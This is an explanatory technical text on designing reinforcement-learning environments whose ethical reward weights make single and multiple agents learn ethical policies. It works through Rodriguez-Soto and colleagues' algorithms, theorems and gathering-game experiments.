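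Such large weights follow from the definition of "best-ethical". If a car could avoid every risk to pedestrians by staying parked, and any journey carried some risk, the best-ethical policy would be to stay parked, and a large enough weight would make the car learn to do so. If the required weight seems absurdly high to a designer, strict priority is probably the wrong demand. Other methods, covered in a later section, set a limit on ethical losses instead.

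The threshold also depends on the states in which the agent has to behave ethically. Dargasz applied the algorithm to her bridge environment, where a robot delivering a package may have to rescue people from the river. The weight was 0.53 when she required ethical behaviour only from the normal starting position, and rose to 3.56 when she required it from every state. The increase came from a state in which the robot had almost reached its destination and had to give up a nearly certain reward to turn back for a rescue.

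The lower weight is enough for a robot that always starts in the same place and follows the policy it has learned. A policy with the highest ethical return from the starting state also has the highest from every state it can reach. The higher weight protects against unexpected events, such as somebody picking the robot up and putting it down next to its destination.

### Why not simply choose a huge weight?

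Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest sufficient weight, although in theory any weight above the threshold, however large, produces the same best policy. They do so because an excessive weight could make agents disregard their own task, which would jeopardise their learning. In their work on several values, they add that a designer may have to pay for the incentives.

A huge weight interferes with learning. Outcomes 4 and 5 are equally ethical but score 4 and 2 on the task, and with w = 1,000 their totals are 10,004 and 10,002. A learning agent estimates these totals from experience, and it can't tell that the first policy scores twice as high on the task unless its estimates are accurate to within about 0.02 per cent.

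The smallest weight also has a drawback, because the unethical policy then scores almost as high as the ethical one. At w = 0.81, outcome 4 totals 12.1 and outcome 2 totals 12.05, so a small error in the estimates could make the agent choose partial generosity. An agent that learns from noisy experience probably does best with a weight moderately above the threshold, which the designer still has to calculate.

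### Computing the weight

Listing 5¹⁰⁰ policies is impossible, so the algorithm in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* considers only policies on the convex hull, which are those that are best for some weighted sum of the task and ethical objectives. The hull always contains a best-ethical policy. The algorithm needs only the part of the hull where the task has weight 1 and the ethical objective has a positive weight.

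To compute this part, the researchers adapt Convex Hull Value Iteration, which Leon Barrett and Srini Narayanan published in 2008. Ordinary value iteration starts with a guess at the best return from each state and repeatedly improves it. For each action, it adds the immediate reward to the discounted return expected from the next state, then keeps the highest result. Barrett and Narayanan's version keeps a set of returns for each state instead of one number. Here, each member of the set is a pair, with one return for the task and one for ethics. After every update, the algorithm discards every pair that is not the best under at least one weight.

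Next, the algorithm picks the pair with the highest ethical return, which belongs to the best-ethical policy. It then solves for a value of w that gives this policy a higher total than every other policy left on the hull.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that the last step needs only one comparison, between the policies with the highest and second-highest ethical return on the hull. This is because each further unit of ethical return along the hull gives up more task return than the one before. In the gatherer example, moving from outcome 1 to outcome 2 loses 0.4 of task return per unit of ethical return, and moving from outcome 2 to outcome 4 loses 0.8, so the last move sets the threshold for the weight. The shortcut works only for policies on the hull. Outcome 3 is more ethical than outcome 2 but lies off the hull. Comparing outcome 4 with outcome 3 would give a threshold of 0.5, which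 is too low, because outcome 2 still has the highest total at w = 0.6.

Computing the hull takes up nearly all the computation time. If the hull contains n policies, computing it takes on the order of n log n times as long as ordinary value iteration. Finding the ethical policy and the weight afterwards involves only sorting and simple inequalities.

The calculation also requires the designer to have a complete model of the environment, including the probability of every outcome of every action. The agent does not need this model because it learns by trial and error. The algorithm works out the best-ethical policy in the course of finding the weight, so a designer who controls the agent could install that policy and skip the training.

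### The 2021 demonstration

The researchers first tested the algorithm on the rubbish problem, which they call the Public Civility Game. The task reward is the same as in the last section, but pushing the rubbish into the bin now earns an evaluative reward of 10, and throwing it at the other agent brings a normative penalty of 10. The relevant part of the convex hull contains three policies.

| What the agent does | Task return | Normative return | Evaluative return | Best policy when w is |
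|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish away regardless | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Gets past without hitting anyone | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Takes the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

Compared with the middle policy, binning the rubbish lowers the task reward by 2.27 − 0.59 = 1.68 and raises the ethical reward by 2.4, so w must exceed 1.68/2.4 = 0.7. This threshold depends on the scale of the ethical reward. If the researchers had used rewards of 1 instead of 10, the same behaviour would have needed a weight above 7.

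A designer who tuned the weight by hand could easily stop too soon. At w = 0.3 the agent no longer hits anybody, so a designer who checked only for injuries would wrongly conclude that it had learned to behave civilly.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues then trained an agent with w = 0.71 in a slightly different version of the game, with two bins and some randomness in the other agent's movement. The two less ethical policies have different returns in this version, but the threshold is again 0.7. The agent used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.7. In fewer than 1,500 episodes, its returns settled at 0.59 for the task and 2.4 for ethics, exactly the values the algorithm had predicted for binning the rubbish.

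The result confirms the arithmetic, as the researchers expected. It also shows that Q-learning can find the right policy when the margin is tiny. At w = 0.71, the ethical policy's total was only 0.012 higher than the next best. But the environment was a small grid with one learning agent, and estimates in a larger one would be less precise. Being civil also reduced the agent's task return from 4.67 to 0.59, partly because the low discount factor makes delayed rewards worth much less.

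Dargasz tested the algorithm outside the tabular setting by training a neural network for 30,000 episodes in an ethical environment built with it. She reports using a weight of 3.45, slightly below the 3.56 she calculated for covering every state. Somebody ended up in the water in 874 of the 1,000 test episodes, and the agent's total reward for rescues was also 874. The agent pushed nobody off the bridge and delivered its package every time. It had also learned where a particular person was going to fall in, and went there to wait. That worked because events always unfolded in the same way, so the test doesn't show how the agent would cope with accidents it couldn't foresee.

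### Several ranked values

Most moral problems involve more than one value. When the designer ranks these values, including the agent's own task as the value of achievement, a policy is ethical if it comes first when policies are compared lexicographically on all of them.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between four actions in a single state. Value 3 ranks highest, followed by value 1, then value 2. The last three columns of the table give each action's total for different sets of weights, with the weights listed in the order of values 1, 2 and 3.

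| Action | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Weights (10, 1, 100) | Weights (3, 1, 4) | Weights (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | −1 | −46 | 15 | 8 |
| B | 1 | −2 | 8 | 808 | 33 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 8 | 843 | 47 | 15 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 2 | 253 | 26 | 10 |

Actions B and C tie on value 3, and C is better on value 1, so C is the ethical action. The weights (10, 1, 100) give C the highest total. The researchers point out that the much smaller weights (3, 1, 4) do too.

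Even these weights are larger than necessary, since C also ranks first when all three weights are 1. Equal weights put B last instead of second, but the agent only needs the best action to rank first. With the other two weights at 1, the weight on value 3 could fall as low as 0.23 and C would still rank first. A value can therefore have absolute priority and the smallest weight. The weight it needs depends on how much the agent could gain on the other values by neglecting it, and here that gain is small.

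The proof that suitable weights always exist builds on the proof for two objectives. The designer starts with the two lowest-ranked values, finds a weight that gives the higher one priority, and merges them into a single reward. That reward then takes the place of the task while the designer finds a weight for the next value up, and the process repeats until every value is included. These weights can grow quickly because each has to outweigh everything merged below it.

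In practice the algorithm finds all the weights at once by linear programming, a standard method for minimising a quantity subject to linear constraints. The ethical policy must score higher than every other policy on the hull by a small margin, every weight must be positive, and the task's weight stays at 1. Among the weights that meet these conditions, the program chooses those that give the ethical policy the lowest total weighted reward, which limits the reward the designer has to provide.

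This was tested on a simulated car that drives across a small grid with two pedestrians and some bumpy areas. The car can move up, left or right at a speed of 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. Its achievement reward is 14 for reaching its destination and −1 for every other step. Hitting a pedestrian gives a safety reward of −10, and driving over a bump gives a comfort reward of −10. The pedestrians choose their crossings at random and sometimes stop. Safety ranks first, then comfort, then achievement.

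The computed part of the hull held 14 policies, and the resulting weights were 1 for the task, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. As in the four-action example, the most important value, here safety, got the smallest weight. A car trained by Q-learning with these weights reached its destination without hitting anyone or driving over a bump. Its task return was 6, compared with 10 for a policy that pursued only the task. The task-only policy lost 20 on one moral value and 7.5 on the other.

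These weights are sufficient but not necessarily the smallest possible. The ethical policy never incurs a penalty, so its total is 6 whatever the weights on safety and comfort, and minimising that total doesn't keep the weights small. The same will happen whenever the moral values consist only of prohibitions that the agent can fully respect. A designer who wants small weights in such a case, to make learning easier, would have to minimise the weights themselves.

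If people later change the ranking of the values, only the algorithm's last two steps need repeating, because the convex hull contains the ethical policy for every possible order. Those steps take a fraction of a second, but the agent also has to be retrained.

### What the calculation costs

Computing the hull takes much longer. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured the time using WalkRoom, a program that generates artificial grids with any number of dimensions. Each dimension stands for one value, and every move along it reduces the reward for that value. They ran every combination of two to nine values and two to nine cells per dimension ten times on a 12-core computer. The table gives average times for grids with seven cells per dimension.

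| Values | States | Time to compute the hull |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Half of the 64 combinations took ten seconds or less, and 13 took more than ten hours. The researchers conclude that computation time grows exponentially with the number of values. Part of this growth comes from the design of the test, because each additional value also multiplies the number of states by seven. But the time per state also rises almost ninefold from four values to seven, so extra values add computation time beyond what the larger number of states accounts for.

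Seven values would be enough for many purposes, but the number of states is a tighter limit. Twenty yes-or-no facts give more than a million combinations, and a real street has far more than twenty relevant facts. At that size, a designer would need either a much faster way to compute the hull or a simplified model of the environment. With a simplified model, the guarantee would hold only as far as the model was accurate.

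### When no policy is best on both parts

The existence proof for a single moral value depends on the assumption from the last section that one policy is best on both the normative and the evaluative part. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* defends this assumption with the principle that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The assumption holds in the Public Civility Game, where taking the rubbish to the bin breaks no norm and also earns the most praise. But it is stronger than the principle, because an agent may be able to keep every norm or do the most praiseworthy thing, but not both.

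In Dargasz's bridge example, no policy is best on both parts of the reward. Somebody is drowning, and another person is standing on the bridge between the robot and the water. The quickest rescue involves pushing that person off, which carries a penalty of 1. Waiting for the person to move avoids the penalty but delays the rescue, which slightly reduces its return. The robot trained on the weighted sum learned to wait, since one step's delay reduced the sum by much less than the penalty would have, and it still arrived in time.

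The algorithm still returns a weight when the assumption fails, but that weight only gives the sum of the two parts priority over the task. If waiting had let the person drown, the robot's choice would have depended on the sizes of the penalty for pushing and the reward for rescuing, and raising w further wouldn't have changed it.

A designer can avoid this problem with the method for several values, by treating the normative and evaluative parts as two separate values and ranking the norms first, praiseworthy acts second and the task last. The proof for ranked values does not assume that one policy is best on every value, since a finite environment always has a policy that comes first in a strict ranking. In the last section's choice between normative and evaluative returns of (0, 2) and (−1, 5), this ranking would make the agent choose (0, 2), which requires weighting the norms more than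 three times as heavily as the evaluative part.

An agent that ranks the norms first would refuse to break a minor norm even to save a life. Ranking rescue first can also cause harm. Dargasz's reason-based robot had learned from its moral judge that rescuing somebody takes priority over not pushing anybody, and in 44 of 1,000 test episodes it pushed a person off the bridge. The robot trained on the weighted sum never pushed anyone off the same bridge, because it had learned that it had time to wait.

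## When every agent must find ethical behaviour worthwhile

With a single agent, the weight on the ethical reward must be high enough that every unethical policy earns less than the best-ethical one. With several agents, each agent's returns depend on what the others do, so the weight it needs and the policy that counts as ethical may both change with their behaviour.

An example from the philosopher Peter Singer, published in 1972, shows why. A child is drowning in a shallow pond, and a passer-by could save it with little sacrifice. Suppose two agents are passing and one is nearer to the child. An agent that walks on arrives on time and gets a task return of 10, while one that wades in arrives late and gets 8. The agent that pulls the child out gets an ethical return of 1. If both wade in, the nearer one reaches the child first. The table lists each agent's task return, followed by its ethical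 return.

| | Far agent wades in | Far agent walks on |
|---|---|---|
| Near agent wades in | Near: 8, 1. Far: 8, 0 | Near: 8, 1. Far: 10, 0 |
| Near agent walks on | Near: 10, 0. Far: 8, 1 | Near: 10, 0. Far: 10, 0 |

The near agent should wade in whatever the far agent does. The far agent should wade in only if the near one doesn't.

### Ethical equilibria

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define ethical behaviour for several agents in two stages. They first hold the policies of all but one agent fixed and apply the single-agent definitions to that agent. Its policy is ethical if it has the highest normative and evaluative returns possible given the others' policies, and best-ethical if it also does best on the task among the ethical policies.

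A joint policy is an ethical equilibrium when every agent's policy is ethical given the others' policies, and a best-ethical equilibrium when every agent's policy is best-ethical.

At the pond, both agents wading in is an ethical equilibrium, because the far agent's ethical return is 0 whether or not it wades in. It isn't a best-ethical equilibrium, because wading in makes the far agent late and earns it no ethical reward. In the best-ethical equilibrium, the near agent wades in and the far one walks on. If the far agent waded in and the near one walked on, the child would still survive, but the near agent would be passing up an ethical reward, so this isn't an ethical equilibrium. The child's survival matters to these definitions only through each agent's own rewards.

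The researchers then require the same policy to be right whatever the others do.

- A policy is ethically dominant if it is ethical against every possible behaviour of the other agents.
- It is best-ethically dominant if it is best-ethical against every possible behaviour of the others.

If every agent has a best-ethically-dominant policy, those policies together form a best-ethically-dominant equilibrium. The pond example has no such equilibrium. Wading in is ethically dominant for both agents, since it never lowers their ethical return. But when the near agent wades in, the far agent does better on its task by walking on.

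Dominance is useful because an agent can learn a dominant policy without a model of the other agents. But many environments, including this one, have no best-ethically-dominant equilibrium.

### Finding the weight

The multi-agent method splits the problem into single-agent problems twice, first to find the behaviour the designer wants and then to find the weight that makes that behaviour worthwhile.

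1. Choose any joint policy. For each agent in turn, hold the others to it, which leaves an ordinary one-agent problem with two rewards. In the apple grid, the researchers had the other agent stand still.
2. Solve each agent's problem with ethics first and the task as a tie-breaker. A version of value iteration that uses a lexicographic ordering does this at the same computational cost as the ordinary version.
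3. Join the resulting policies. This is the target joint policy.
4. For each agent in turn, hold the others to the target policy.
5. Compute the ethical weight each agent needs in this new problem, using the single-agent algorithm from the last section.
6. Use the largest of these weights for everyone.

The designer can start from any joint policy only if each agent has a single best-ethical policy that stays the same whatever the other agents do. The researchers therefore assume a strict version of the best-ethically-dominant equilibrium, in which no other ethical policy does as well on the task. This assumption fails at the pond, so the starting point matters there. If the designer starts with both agents walking on, each agent's best-ethical response is to wade in. Step 3 combines these responses into a target where both agents wade in and the far agent's effort is wasted.

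In step 4, the designer has to keep the other agents on the target policy because an agent's incentive to behave unethically can depend on what the others do, even when the right policy doesn't.

*Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies*, a 2022 workshop paper by Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, applies the process to the Public Civility Game. This time both agents learn, and the rubbish may block either agent's path. The closest alternative to binning it is again to get past without hitting anyone.

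| Agent | Task return, getting past safely | Task return, using the bin | Task return lost | Ethical return gained | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.59 | −0.59 | 1.18 | 2.4 | 0.49 |
| Right | 2.27 | 0.59 | 1.68 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

The left agent needs a smaller weight because its destination is one cell further away. Its arrival reward already comes one step later than the right agent's, so the delay from using the bin reduces its discounted reward by less. With a discount factor of 0.7, its loss is 0.7 times the right agent's.

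The larger weight is 0.7, and the researchers add a small margin to get 0.71. Both agents trained with this weight, each using its own Q-learning algorithm. They learned to take the rubbish to the bin, and their rewards settled at the predicted values.

The left agent would behave ethically with any weight above 0.49, so it receives a stronger incentive than it needs. A designer could give each agent its own weight and get the same behaviour. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use one weight for all agents because they consider it unfair to reward some more than others for the same good conduct.

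The process runs the single-agent algorithm once per agent. Each run gets much larger as agents are added, because the state includes every agent's position. In the apple grid, which has 12 cells, each extra agent multiplies the number of states by at least 12.

### The guarantees

Three theorems support the method. In the formulas below, πᵢ is agent i's policy in the target equilibrium, qᵢ is any other policy for that agent, and q₋ᵢ is any joint policy of the other agents. V0 is the agent's task return, and Ve is its ethical return, the sum of the normative and evaluative parts.

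**Theorem 1.** If an environment has a best-ethically-dominant equilibrium, there is an ethical weight w above 0 that makes this equilibrium dominant under the combined reward. For every agent, every qᵢ and every q₋ᵢ,

V0(πᵢ, q₋ᵢ) + w·Ve(πᵢ, q₋ᵢ) ≥ V0(qᵢ, q₋ᵢ) + w·Ve(qᵢ, q₋ᵢ).

For any fixed behaviour of the other agents, the single-agent proof shows that a large enough weight makes πᵢ the best choice. In a finite environment, the others have only finitely many deterministic joint policies, so the largest of the weights needed makes πᵢ the best choice whichever of these policies they follow.

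The theorem doesn't rule out ties, so a second, unethical equilibrium could remain at exactly the weight that makes the target dominant. In the workshop paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that any slightly larger weight removes the unethical equilibria, which is why they add a margin to the weight. The 2023 version of the theorem omits this result, but a designer should still add the margin.

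Theorem 1 establishes that a sufficient weight exists, but the process might not find it because it tests each agent only against others that already behave ethically. Dominance requires a weight that is sufficient however the other agents behave. The researchers add an assumption to close this gap.

**Condition 1.** At any weight w, the target equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium under the combined reward if and only if it is also a dominant equilibrium.

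Every dominant equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, so the only restriction is that the Nash equilibrium must also be dominant. This means that a weight large enough to keep an agent ethical when the other agents are ethical is also large enough however the others behave.

The researchers explain the condition with the drowning child, where one rescuer is enough. Suppose now that the two agents are equally far from the child, so that if both wade in, each has an even chance of getting there first. Wading in still lowers an agent's task return from 10 to 8. If the other agent walks on, the rescuer is sure of the ethical reward and wades in when

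8 + w > 10,

which means when w is above 2. If the other agent wades in too, the expected ethical return is only 0.5, so the agent wades in when

8 + 0.5w > 10,

which means when w is above 4. An ethical companion makes good behaviour less rewarding because it may get to the child first. The process holds the other agent to wading in, finds the threshold of 4, and so also covers the easier case.

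This version of the pond has a best-ethically-dominant equilibrium, but it is wasteful because both agents wade in and one always arrives too late to help. When the agents were at different distances, the far one could avoid this waste by walking on, but then its best policy depended on what the near one did. The two assumptions therefore tend to conflict. Condition 1 suits environments where a few agents can do what is needed for everybody, but in those environments an agent's best policy often depends on whether another agent is already doing it.

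**Theorem 2.** If Condition 1 holds and the target equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium at weight w, it is also a dominant equilibrium at w.

The proof takes only a few lines because Condition 1 already assumes what the theorem concludes. The hard part for a designer is showing that a particular environment meets the condition.

**Theorem 3.** If each agent's ethical reward changes from RN + RE to (a·RN + c) + (b·RE + d), where a and b are positive, and Condition 1 holds both before and after the change, then running the process again gives the same target behaviour.

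Multiplying the rewards changes the size of the returns but not which policy has the highest normative or evaluative return, so the same policies remain ethical and the process finds a new weight that suits the rescaled rewards. The numbers a, b, c and d may differ between agents. The constants c and d have no effect as long as every policy receives them for the same number of steps. If an episode ended when the agent reached its destination, however, a bonus at every step would reward the agent for taking longer to get there.

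A designer therefore doesn't need to choose carefully between a reward of 1 or 10 for a good deed, except in environments where no policy is best on both parts of the ethical reward, such as the apple grid discussed in an earlier section.

### When good behaviour needs company

Condition 1 fails when behaving well is worthwhile only if others do the same. A game called the stag hunt illustrates this, though the example doesn't come from the papers. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. If both cooperate, each gets a task return of 4. A hunter who cooperates alone gets 0, and one who defects to chase a hare always gets 3. Suppose the hunters have promised to cooperate, and the designer sets an ethical penalty of 1 for defecting, which becomes w after weighting. The table shows one hunter's combined return.

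| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 − w | 3 − w |

A hunter can avoid the penalty only by cooperating, whatever the other hunter does, so mutual cooperation is a strict best-ethically-dominant equilibrium and Theorem 1 applies. The process correctly picks this equilibrium as the target, then fixes the other hunter's behaviour as cooperation and looks for a weight w at which the payoff for cooperating, 4, is greater than the payoff for not cooperating, 3 − w. Any weight above 0 satisfies this, so the process might return 0.1.

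At w = 0.1, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria. Two defectors get 2.9 each, and either would get 0 by switching to cooperation alone. For cooperation to be dominant, a hunter whose partner defects must do at least as well by cooperating as by defecting, which requires w to be at least 3. At exactly 3, both options give 0 and mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so the designer needs a weight above 3 to rule it out.

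Learning agents could easily end up in the bad equilibrium. Early in training, when agents choose actions roughly at random, each hunter meets a cooperator about half the time. With w = 0.1, cooperating then yields an average of 2 and defecting yields 2.9, so both hunters begin learning to defect. Cooperation is better only with a partner that cooperates more than 72.5 per cent of the time.

This problem does not arise when a hunter gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. Suppose mutual cooperation still gives each hunter 4, but a lone defector gets 6, two defectors get 2 each and a lone cooperator gets 1. A hunter then needs a weight above 2 to cooperate with a cooperator and above 1 to cooperate with a defector. The process finds the threshold of 2, and any weight above it is enough in both cases.

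A designer could guard against this failure by repeating steps 4 to 6 with the other agents held to selfish policies and taking the larger result. In the stag hunt, this gives the right threshold of 3. It roughly doubles the computation, and it could still fail if an agent is most tempted to act unethically when the others mix good and bad behaviour. A cruder safeguard is to divide the largest possible difference in task return by the smallest possible ethical lapse. In the stag hunt, that gives 4/1 = 4, which is more than enough. In a large environment, however, the result could be high enough to cause the learning problems described in the last section.

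With finer control over the rewards, the designer could, for instance, promise slightly more than 3 to any hunter who cooperates alone. Cooperation would then be dominant without a penalty for defecting, and the designer would never have to give this reward once both hunters had learned to cooperate. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) studies this kind of redesign. It characterises which joint policies a designer can turn into a game's only equilibrium, and gives an efficient algorithm that does so with close to the smallest possible change to the game. But its results are for zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The stag hunt is not zero-sum, and neither are most situations in which agents can help each other.

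Another option is to influence just one of the agents. If one hunter reliably cooperates, the other does best to cooperate too, even with no ethical reward. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that guiding every agent is often impractical, for example when many cars have to merge onto a motorway. They instead give extra guidance to a single agent, so that the others adapt to it and the group settles on the preferred equilibrium. In their setting the agents share one task, and all the candidate equilibria achieve it equally well, so it is less clear how well the method would work in a stag hunt between agents with separate goals. The designer must also be able to control how one of the agents makes decisions.

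### The case for changing the environment

Environment design is meant for situations where the designer doesn't have that control. Other people's agents may use algorithms that ignore the ethical reward or put it last. Rodríguez Soto traces the approach to mechanism design, a field that takes participants' preferences as given and designs incentives that lead them to a socially desirable outcome. He also draws on research into social dilemmas, where everyone ends up worse off because each person pursues their own interest. A structural solution changes the rules, typically by adding rewards or sanctions.

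Merging the rewards matters because agents trained on a single combined reward cannot rank the objectives for themselves, as Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) point out in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*. A further advantage of dominance is that each owner's agent does best by behaving ethically even if other owners train theirs badly.

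All this assumes that agents learn from the reward the designer provides. But a reward is a number in the training program, and owners who run their own training can replace it. The designer then has to offer or withhold something the owners care about, such as money or access to a marketplace. The method suits a designer who fully controls the incentives but has no control over the algorithms. The operator of a shared simulator or trading platform might be in that position, but a city that wants other companies' delivery robots to behave well would first need the power to fine those companies.

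To calculate the weight, the designer also needs to know every agent's task reward, which an owner may want to keep secret or misreport to get a better deal. The calculation also requires the discount factor, which owners normally choose along with the algorithm.

In the Public Civility Game, the weight needed to make ethical behaviour worthwhile depends on the agent's discount factor, γ. Binning the rubbish takes the right agent one step longer than waiting for the other agent to move and then pushing the rubbish aside. The published returns imply that the right agent will prefer binning only if the weight exceeds 2.1 − 2γ. That threshold is 0.7 when γ is 0.7, as published, but 1.1 when γ is 0.5. If an owner used a discount factor of 0.5 to train an agent in the environment built with a weight of 0.71, the agent would learn to push the rubbish aside. A designer who doesn't know the owners'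 discount factors would have to calculate the weight for a range of them and use the highest weight.

Control over rewards can also be abused. Wu and colleagues note that the person modifying a game may be a benevolent designer or a malevolent adversary, and the same mathematics applies to both.

### Checking whether the guarantees apply

Before relying on the theorems, a designer has to know that the environment has a best-ethically-dominant equilibrium. This is easy to see in a small table, but a Markov game has too many joint policies to list. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues leave a practical test for future work and note that testing for dominant equilibria in Markov games is an open problem.

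For the apple grid they give an informal argument instead. They say that, whatever the other agent does, an agent should gather as many apples as it can until it has enough to survive, then donate any surplus while the box has room. If the box is full, it should keep gathering from the ground. They support this with a table of immediate rewards for a state in which both agents have a surplus, the box is partly full and no apples are nearby. In that state, donating earns 0.7w − 1, taking from the box earns −w and anything else earns 0, regardless of what the other agent does.

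The argument fails in states where the agents compete for apples. Suppose both stand on the same cell, which the rules allow, with apples on two neighbouring cells. The weaker gatherer gets an apple only if it moves to the cell the other agent doesn't choose, so no single policy gathers the most apples against every opponent. Strictly speaking, the weaker gatherer therefore has no best-ethically-dominant policy, and Theorem 1 doesn't cover the environment the researchers built to illustrate it. Their agents learned to share apples anyway, as the next section describes. This is experimental evidence that the method can work where its guarantees don't apply.

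Mayoral-Macau and colleagues drop the dominance requirement and require only that at least one Nash equilibrium under the combined reward be best-ethical. They consider the 2023 method's assumptions strict, especially that agents observe the whole state and learn with algorithms guaranteed to converge, and say these assumptions severely limit the size of the environments it can handle. The pond with one near and one far agent meets the weaker requirement at any weight above 2, where the only equilibrium is the one in which only the near agent wades in.

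The stag hunt also meets this condition, even at w = 0.1, where mutual defection is stable too. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues assume, without proving it, that a sufficient weight exists. They search for one by training agents at successive candidate weights and checking whether the agents' ethical returns come close to those of an ethical reference policy. In a stag hunt, the result would depend on which equilibrium the agents happened to learn. A weight could pass because the designer's agents learned to cooperate, but other people's agents could still learn to defect under the same rewards.

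## Tests in the gathering game, from two agents to five

The apple grid from the earlier sections is called the Ethical Gathering Game. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues adapted it from the Gathering Game, in which apples stop growing once the agents have picked every one, so greedy agents can use up a shared resource. In the ethical version apples always grow back, but an agent may still gather too few to survive.

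### The two-agent game

Two agents move around a three-by-four grid. Three of the cells grow apples, and each holds one at the start. When one of these cells is empty, it has a 5 per cent chance of growing a new apple at each step, unless an agent is standing on it. At every step an agent can move in one of four directions, stand still, donate an apple to the box or take one out. If both agents try to take the last apple in the box, one of them gets it at random, regardless of gathering skill.

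| Event | Task reward | Ethical reward |
|---|---|---|
| A step spent with fewer than ten apples | −1 | 0 |
| Gathering an apple | +1 | 0 |
| Donating a surplus apple when the box has room | −1 | +0.7 |
| Trying to take from the box with ten or more apples | 0 | −1 |

Both agents are penalised for each step they spend with fewer than ten apples, so they have a strong reason to meet their own needs first. The ethical reward doesn't conflict with this, because an agent earns nothing for donating until it has more than ten.

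If 40 apples grow during a game and the box holds five, the game has more than five million states. The researchers simplified it by having each agent see its own apples only as none, too few, exactly enough or more than enough, and the box as empty, holding one apple, partly full or full. This leaves 18,432 states and, with seven actions in each, 129,024 entries in an agent's table of estimates. The simplification discards information that matters, because an agent can't tell whether it has one apple or nine, or see how many the other agent has. The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes that an agent sees the full state, so it doesn't strictly cover these agents.

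### The weights

A donation changes the agent's reward by 0.7w − 1, which is positive only when the weight w is above about 1.43, as worked out earlier. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used the procedure from the last section to calculate the weight for three box sizes.

| Box capacity | Ethical weight | Immediate gain from a donation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 apple | 2.2 | 0.54 |
| 5 apples | 2.6 | 0.82 |
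| 15 apples | 1.9 | 0.33 |

For the five-apple box, the weaker gatherer needed a weight of 2.6 and the better one needed 1.6, as the researchers expected. They used the larger weight for both, so the better gatherer gains 0.82 per apple when it donates, though 0.12 would have been enough. The weight doesn't rise or fall steadily with the size of the box, and the researchers don't explain why.

All three weights are well above 1.43 because a donation also uses up a step. Suppose an agent has a spare apple and is standing next to another that nobody else will take. With a discount factor of 0.8, its reward over the next two steps is

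- (0.7w − 1) + 0.8 if it donates first and then gathers, and
- 1 + 0.8(0.7w − 1) if it gathers first and then donates.

Donating first is better only if 0.7w − 1 is greater than 1, which requires a weight above 2.86. The published weights are all lower, so in this situation an agent does better to gather first. A best-ethical agent would donate first, because waiting a step reduces the discounted ethical reward from 0.7 to 0.56. The published weights therefore fall slightly short of the strict definition, though a one-step delay is unlikely to cause a death. The calculation may have missed this because discounting makes a reward 100 steps away worth almost nothing at the start of the game.

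### What the two agents learned

Each agent ran its own Q-learning algorithm and treated the other as part of the environment. They trained together for 60,000 episodes of 1,500 steps, which took about a day for each box size. For comparison, the researchers trained another pair on the task reward alone. They ran each pair's learned policies in 50 simulations of 400 steps. About 40 apples grow in each simulation, twice as many as the two agents need to survive.

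The table gives the average number of apples at the end. The Gini ratio measures inequality between the agents. With two agents, it is the difference between their apple counts divided by the total they hold, so 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one agent has all the apples.

| Training | Weaker gatherer | Better gatherer | Box | Both survive | Gini ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% | 0.6 |
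| Ethical, box of 1 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Ethical, box of 5 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Ethical, box of 15 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

Even a box that held only one apple was enough to keep both agents alive, because the weaker gatherer emptied it about as fast as the better one filled it. In one run with this box, the better gatherer first secured its own survival, then donated apples between steps 121 and 190. The weaker one took apples between steps 122 and 183.

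The weaker gatherer also donated once it had enough apples, if the box had room. In a run with the largest box, it gave apples at steps 220 and 267.

Inequality, measured by the Gini ratio, fell as the box grew, but the weaker gatherer ended with fewer apples, 15.5 when the box could hold one and 12.4 when it could hold 15. Inequality fell because both agents put their surplus into the box, where more than a third of all the apples lay unused at the end. Agents receive the ethical reward for donating an apple whether or not anybody needs it, so a bigger box mainly gave them more room to store apples that neither could take without a penalty.

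The improvement in survival is much too large to be due to luck in the simulations, but 50 successes out of 50 would be fairly likely even if the true failure rate were a few per cent. The simulations reused the same trained policies, so we can't tell from them how often a fresh round of training would succeed. They also don't confirm the theorems. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue only informally that ethical behaviour is dominant in this game, and their argument fails when the agents compete for apples, for the reasons given in the last section.

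### Agents that keep the rewards separate

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also tried keeping the two rewards separate. Using the five-apple box, they trained each agent with a version of Q-learning that follows a lexicographic ordering. When both agents put ethics first, both survived and the box filled up, but the better gatherer ended with about five fewer apples than after training on the merged reward. When both agents put the task first, neither used the box and only the better gatherer survived.

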